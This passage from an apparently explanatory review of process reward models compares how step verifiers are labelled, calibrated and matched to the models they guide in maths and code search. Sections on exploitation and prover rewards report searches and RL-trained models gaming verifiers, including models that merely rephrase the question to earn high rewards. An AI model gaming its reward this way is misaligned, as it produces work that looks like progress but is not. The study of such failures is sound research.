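4. Label the step with the share of correct endings (a soft label), or with 1 if any ending is correct and 0 if none is (a hard label).
5. Train the verifier to predict these labels.

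Math-Shepherd used eight endings per step and trained on hard labels, mainly for convenience. A hard label marks a step as good if at least one ending reaches the correct answer. If the completer succeeds with probability *p*, the verifier therefore learns to predict 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ instead of *p*.

| Chance that one ending is correct | Chance that the hard label is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 |
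| 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.996 |

With enough data, a verifier trained on hard labels still ranks steps in the right order. It separates steps that cannot lead to a correct answer from steps that can, but it gives nearly the same score to a step with a 30 percent chance of doing so and one with a 50 percent chance.

Wang, Li and colleagues used LLemma-7B as the completer but applied the verifier to models with up to 70 billion parameters, so its scores reflected a much smaller model's chances of reaching the right answer. The verifier still worked well for choosing among 256 finished solutions. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, LLaMA2-70B was right 39.4 percent of the time with majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Accuracy was 40.4 percent with an outcome verifier, which scores only complete solutions, and 44.5 percent with the step verifier. The mismatch between models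 probably matters less here than in a search, because the solutions are already complete.

Wang, Li and colleagues also compared rollout labels with their own judgements of 160 steps. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four endings per step, the hard labels matched their judgements 86 percent of the time. More endings made agreement worse, apparently because an ending can reach the right answer by luck after a wrong step. Larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, which is a good reason to use a large completer if the labels are meant to measure correctness. But a large completer would overrate steps like the hard integral if the labels are meant to guide a small model.

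### Verifiers trained on other models' solutions

The best-known dataset of human step labels is PRM800K, in which crowd workers labelled the steps of solutions by GPT-4. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier on it for Google's PaLM 2 and found this "largely ineffective". Even best-of-N sampling easily exploited the verifier's errors. They suspect this happened because GPT-4's solutions were too different from PaLM 2's, but they give no figures.

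They then had PaLM 2 write 16 solutions to each question and 16 endings from each step, using the same prompt as in the search. The resulting verifier was good enough for all their search experiments. But the new data changed both the model that wrote the solutions and the kind of label, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. PRM800K's labels don't depend on endings, so the problem can't have been that GPT-4 finishes solutions better than PaLM 2.

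Wang, Li and colleagues also found that their rollout data worked better than PRM800K on MATH. They give the same explanation, but they had four times as much data, which may account for some of the difference.

A second experiment by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its earlier answers, provides better evidence. The step verifier trained on the original model's answers was worse at choosing among the revised answers than an outcome verifier trained on the revision model's answers. The step verifier had beaten an outcome verifier on the original model's answers, so changing the model reversed the order. The new outcome verifier also read the earlier attempts, but this helped it only slightly.

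Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar reversal after they trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning, using their verifier's scores as rewards.

| Mistral-7B on MATH | Majority voting | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.1% | 37.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.3% | 41.1% |

They think the verifier was no longer good enough for the improved model. Or the training may have taught the model to write solutions that the verifier overrates. The differences are only one or two points on 500 problems, and the verifier still beat majority voting on the easier GSM8K problems, so this is weak evidence of mismatch.

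Training on the base model's own rollouts doesn't prevent a search from exploiting the verifier. Snell and colleagues tested beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step and extends them. It clearly beat best-of-N with few samples but often did worse than best-of-N with more, and on easy questions its accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps, and others had only one or two steps. Guidance had led the search to prefixes that the base model rarely writes.

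### Which verifiers transfer

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tried several public step verifiers on models from the Llama and Qwen families. They conclude that verifiers generalise poorly across models, and they recommend choosing the search method to suit the verifier. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the choice of verifier made a large difference:

| Verifier | Who wrote its training solutions | Search with Llama-3.1-8B |
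|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B version | Mistral-7B | Poor, even below majority voting |
| RLHFlow, two versions | Mistral-7B or DeepSeek-Math-7B | Poor, even below majority voting |
| Skywork | Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math | Improves with more samples |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Improves with more samples |

None of these verifiers were trained on Llama 3.1's solutions, so a match between training data and base model can't explain why some worked and others didn't. General quality seems a better explanation, since Liu and colleagues found that search accuracy rose with a verifier's ability to judge individual steps.

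Their main result also counts against a strict rule that a verifier's training text must come from the base model. With a suitable verifier and search method, a Llama model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH, even though none of the verifiers they tested was trained on the small model's own solutions. The experiment doesn't show whether a matched verifier would have done even better.

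Poor verifiers hurt search more than they hurt selection among finished solutions. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers, best-of-N usually beat the methods that select at every step. This makes sense because a search uses the verifier repeatedly, and one bad choice can eliminate every good solution.

A verifier may also learn the habits of the model that wrote its training text. In one example, an RLHFlow verifier trained on Mistral's solutions gave high scores to short, wrong answers, while the one trained on DeepSeek's solutions led to a longer, correct solution. Mistral's training solutions averaged 237 tokens and DeepSeek's 333, so the difference is in the direction we would expect, though one example can't establish the cause.

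### Overrating a model's chances

An ordinary step verifier gives a partial solution the same score whichever model will finish it. If two models have different chances of success, the score must be wrong for at least one of them. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured these errors for six models in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had each model complete its own partial solutions several times, then compared its success rate with the score from a widely used seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math verifier.

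The table shows the average squared error before and after they recalibrated the verifier for each model. AIME is a harder competition than MATH.

| Model | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Before recalibration, most of the verifier's error came from scores that were too high. On MATH, the error was largest for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B. On AIME, it was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, even though it solved the most problems, so model weakness can't fully explain the error. R1-Qwen-7B learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its failed attempts may look more convincing than those of a one-billion-parameter model, or its style may be unfamiliar to the verifier.

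The error of 0.003 for Llama-3.2-1B is weak evidence that the verifier is accurate, because the model solves only 0.4 percent of AIME problems. A verifier that gave every step a score of zero would also have a tiny error.

To recalibrate the verifier, Park and colleagues took 500 training problems, sampled eight solutions to each, and generated eight endings from every step, or about 640,000 endings if each solution has 20 steps. They then fine-tuned a small part of the verifier to predict the median success rate and a range around it. Simpler corrections, which apply the same adjustment to every score, worked poorly on AIME because the size of the error varied from problem to problem.

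As Park and colleagues point out, recalibration isn't necessary for picking the best of several candidates. It matters for their own application, which is deciding how many solutions to sample. To have probability C of getting at least one correct solution, a model that succeeds with probability *p* needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

samples, rounded up. For C = 0.99, that means two samples if *p* is 0.9 but 21 if *p* is 0.2. A verifier that overrates the model therefore stops the sampling too early.

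| Llama-3.2-1B on MATH | Average samples per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 64 samples | 64 | 47.6% |
| Number set by the original verifier | 1 | 22.8% |
| Number set by the recalibrated verifier | 41 | 46.2% |

Park and colleagues used the recalibrated verifier only to choose the number of samples and kept the original for ranking them. Their experiment shows that scores need to be calibrated to the model when their absolute values matter, but it doesn't show that the original verifier ranked this model's solutions badly. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), which calibrates verifiers with a method from optimal transport, likewise defines success by the steered model's own remaining steps.

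### Rollouts from a different prover

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make the most direct argument against using only the base model's rollouts. They argue that a verifier should measure how much a step improves the chances that a different policy, which they call the prover, will solve the problem. Their argument applies to guiding a search and training a model, but not to finding mistakes, since they think a useful step may be repetitive or even wrong.

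If μ is the prover, the progress made by a step is its advantage:

A^μ = V^μ(after the step) − V^μ(before the step)

Setlur and colleagues add this to the value under the base model:

score = V(after the step) + α A^μ

where α sets the weight of progress. The base model's own advantage may not add much. If the base model almost always fails, its value is close to zero both before and after a step. In reinforcement learning, the standard algorithm already uses the base model's advantages, so adding them again gives no new information.

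A very strong prover is no better, because it can succeed after almost any step. In a made-up example, the base model succeeds 30 percent of the time after a good step and 15 percent after a poor one. A best-of-K prover draws K endings from the base model and succeeds if any of them is correct. Its probability of success is 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ, where V is the base model's probability of success after the step.

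| Prover | Value after good step | Value after poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A useful prover therefore has to distinguish the base model's good steps from its bad ones, and its assessment of those steps shouldn't differ too much from the base model's. Theorem 3.1 of Setlur and colleagues gives a lower bound on the improvement from one training update. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the base model's steps, and falls when those advantages conflict with the base model's own. The proof assumes exact values, which trained verifiers don't provide.

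The search experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With a best-of-4 prover, beam search was over 8 percent more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome verifier. For the 9-billion-parameter model, it was eight times as compute-efficient as beam search with the base model's values alone. For the smallest model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

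This only partly conflicts with rollout labelling. The base model's value is part of the score, and only that value is used to select the final answer. The best-of-4 prover draws all its samples from the base model, and its value is an exact function of the base model's value. If the base model generated the completions, Math-Shepherd's hard labels would likewise give the value under a best-of-8 prover.

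Although the prover's value contains no new information, it helps by changing how beam search ranks steps from different partial solutions. Suppose one step lowers a solution's value from 0.60 to 0.55, while another raises a different solution's value from 0.30 to 0.50. The first step ranks higher by the base model's value alone. With a best-of-4 prover and α = 1, the scores are 0.53 and 0.68, so the second ranks higher. The first would be the better choice if the base model had to finish the solution alone. But a search goes on to try many continuations, and Setlur and colleagues argue that rewarding progress helps it explore. In their tests, the beam contained a correct solution more often with the progress term than without it.

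They also tried each Gemma model as a prover for the others. The 9-billion model was the best prover for the 2-billion and 27-billion models, and the 27-billion model was the best for the 9-billion one. So another model's rollouts can help, even when that model is weaker than the base model. These experiments still used the base model's value in the score, so they don't show that another model's value could replace it.

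In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's advantages to the reward made training about six times as sample-efficient and raised final accuracy by more than 7 percent, compared with rewarding only correct answers. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by their value under a strong prover, the trained models merely rephrased the question. The strong prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so those steps received high rewards without making progress.

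### Finding mistakes

Rollout labels do worst when the goal is to find mistakes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of verifier on three kinds of labels. They tested each verifier on finding the first wrong step in a solution and on choosing the best of eight finished solutions. For finding mistakes, they report F1, a score out of 100 that balances accuracy on faulty and correct solutions.

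| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding mistakes (F1) | Best of 8, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner because both labelled the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues explain that a completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step, or the wrong answer from a correct one. This makes rollout labels a noisy measure of whether a step is correct, but they are still a suitable measure of the completer's chance of reaching the right answer.

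The verifiers' order reverses when they are used to choose solutions, where only the final answer counts. The solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which belongs to the same family as the model that generated the endings for the rollout labels. The result fits the idea that a model's own values guide it best. But the spread among the three verifiers is only one percentage point, and simple majority voting beat them all with 66.2 percent.

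Multiplying the scores of all the steps, as Zhang and colleagues did, may have put the rollout verifier at a disadvantage. Multiplication is reasonable if each score is the probability that one step is correct, since a solution is sound only if every step is. But rollout scores all predict the same final outcome. If a correct solution's scores rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, their product is only 0.19, although the last score shows that the solution is right. When Zhang and colleagues compared scoring rules, the last step's score worked best for rollout verifiers, as Snell and colleagues had also found. Products and minimums worked better for verifiers trained on judgements of correctness.

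For their final verifiers, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was. In a test on the 860,000 samples, about 40 percent passed this filter, and a verifier trained on them found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The final seven-billion-parameter verifier reached an F1 of 73.5 for finding mistakes and an accuracy of 67.6 percent when choosing among eight solutions.

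This is the same verifier that transferred well to Llama 3.1 and overestimated models' chances of success in the calibration tests. The filtering may help explain both results. It pushed the labels towards correctness, which doesn't depend on the model, so the verifier should be useful for many models. But a weak model can fail to finish a problem even after a correct step, so the verifier's scores are too high as estimates of that model's chance of success.

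### Matched and outdated value models

Several recent systems for value-guided search, including *KARL* and *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, train on completions generated by the model they steer. *ReST-RL*, which focuses mainly on programming, first improves a language model with reinforcement learning, then trains a value model on tree searches run with the improved model.

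The tree search repeatedly selects a promising partial program, has the language model write five continuations, runs them against test cases, and averages the results at every earlier point in the program. Because the search visits promising branches more often, these averages can be higher than the language model's ordinary value. Suppose a partial program has two equally likely next lines, with values of 0.2 and 0.8. The ordinary value is 0.5, but if the search visits the better line three times as often, the average is 0.65. The training text may come from the right model, but the labels partly reflect the search.

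*ReST-RL* also tests the effect of a mismatch between the value model and the model it guides. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it guided the improved model with either a new value model or one trained before those rounds. The scores are the average share of test cases passed on APPS and the share of problems solved on the other two benchmarks.

| Guidance for the improved model | APPS | BigCodeBench | MATH |
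|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.476 | – |
| Outdated value model | 0.630 | 0.496 | 0.862 |
| Matched value model | 0.642 | 0.506 | 0.872 |

The outdated value model provided about 84 percent of the gain on APPS and two thirds of the gain on BigCodeBench. Those are large shares, given that reinforcement learning had raised the unguided model's APPS score from 0.118 to 0.565. The matched value model was still about one point better on all five benchmarks, including two others in mathematics and science. The results have no error bars, and all five comparisons used the same two value models, so the consistent difference may partly reflect luck in training them.

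Although the value model was trained only on code, it also raised the original model's accuracy on MATH from 78.0 to 82.8 percent. A Qwen2.5 step verifier raised the same model's average score on code only slightly, from 0.503 to 0.516, while the value model raised it to 0.615. That verifier was built for mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the source of its training text matters.
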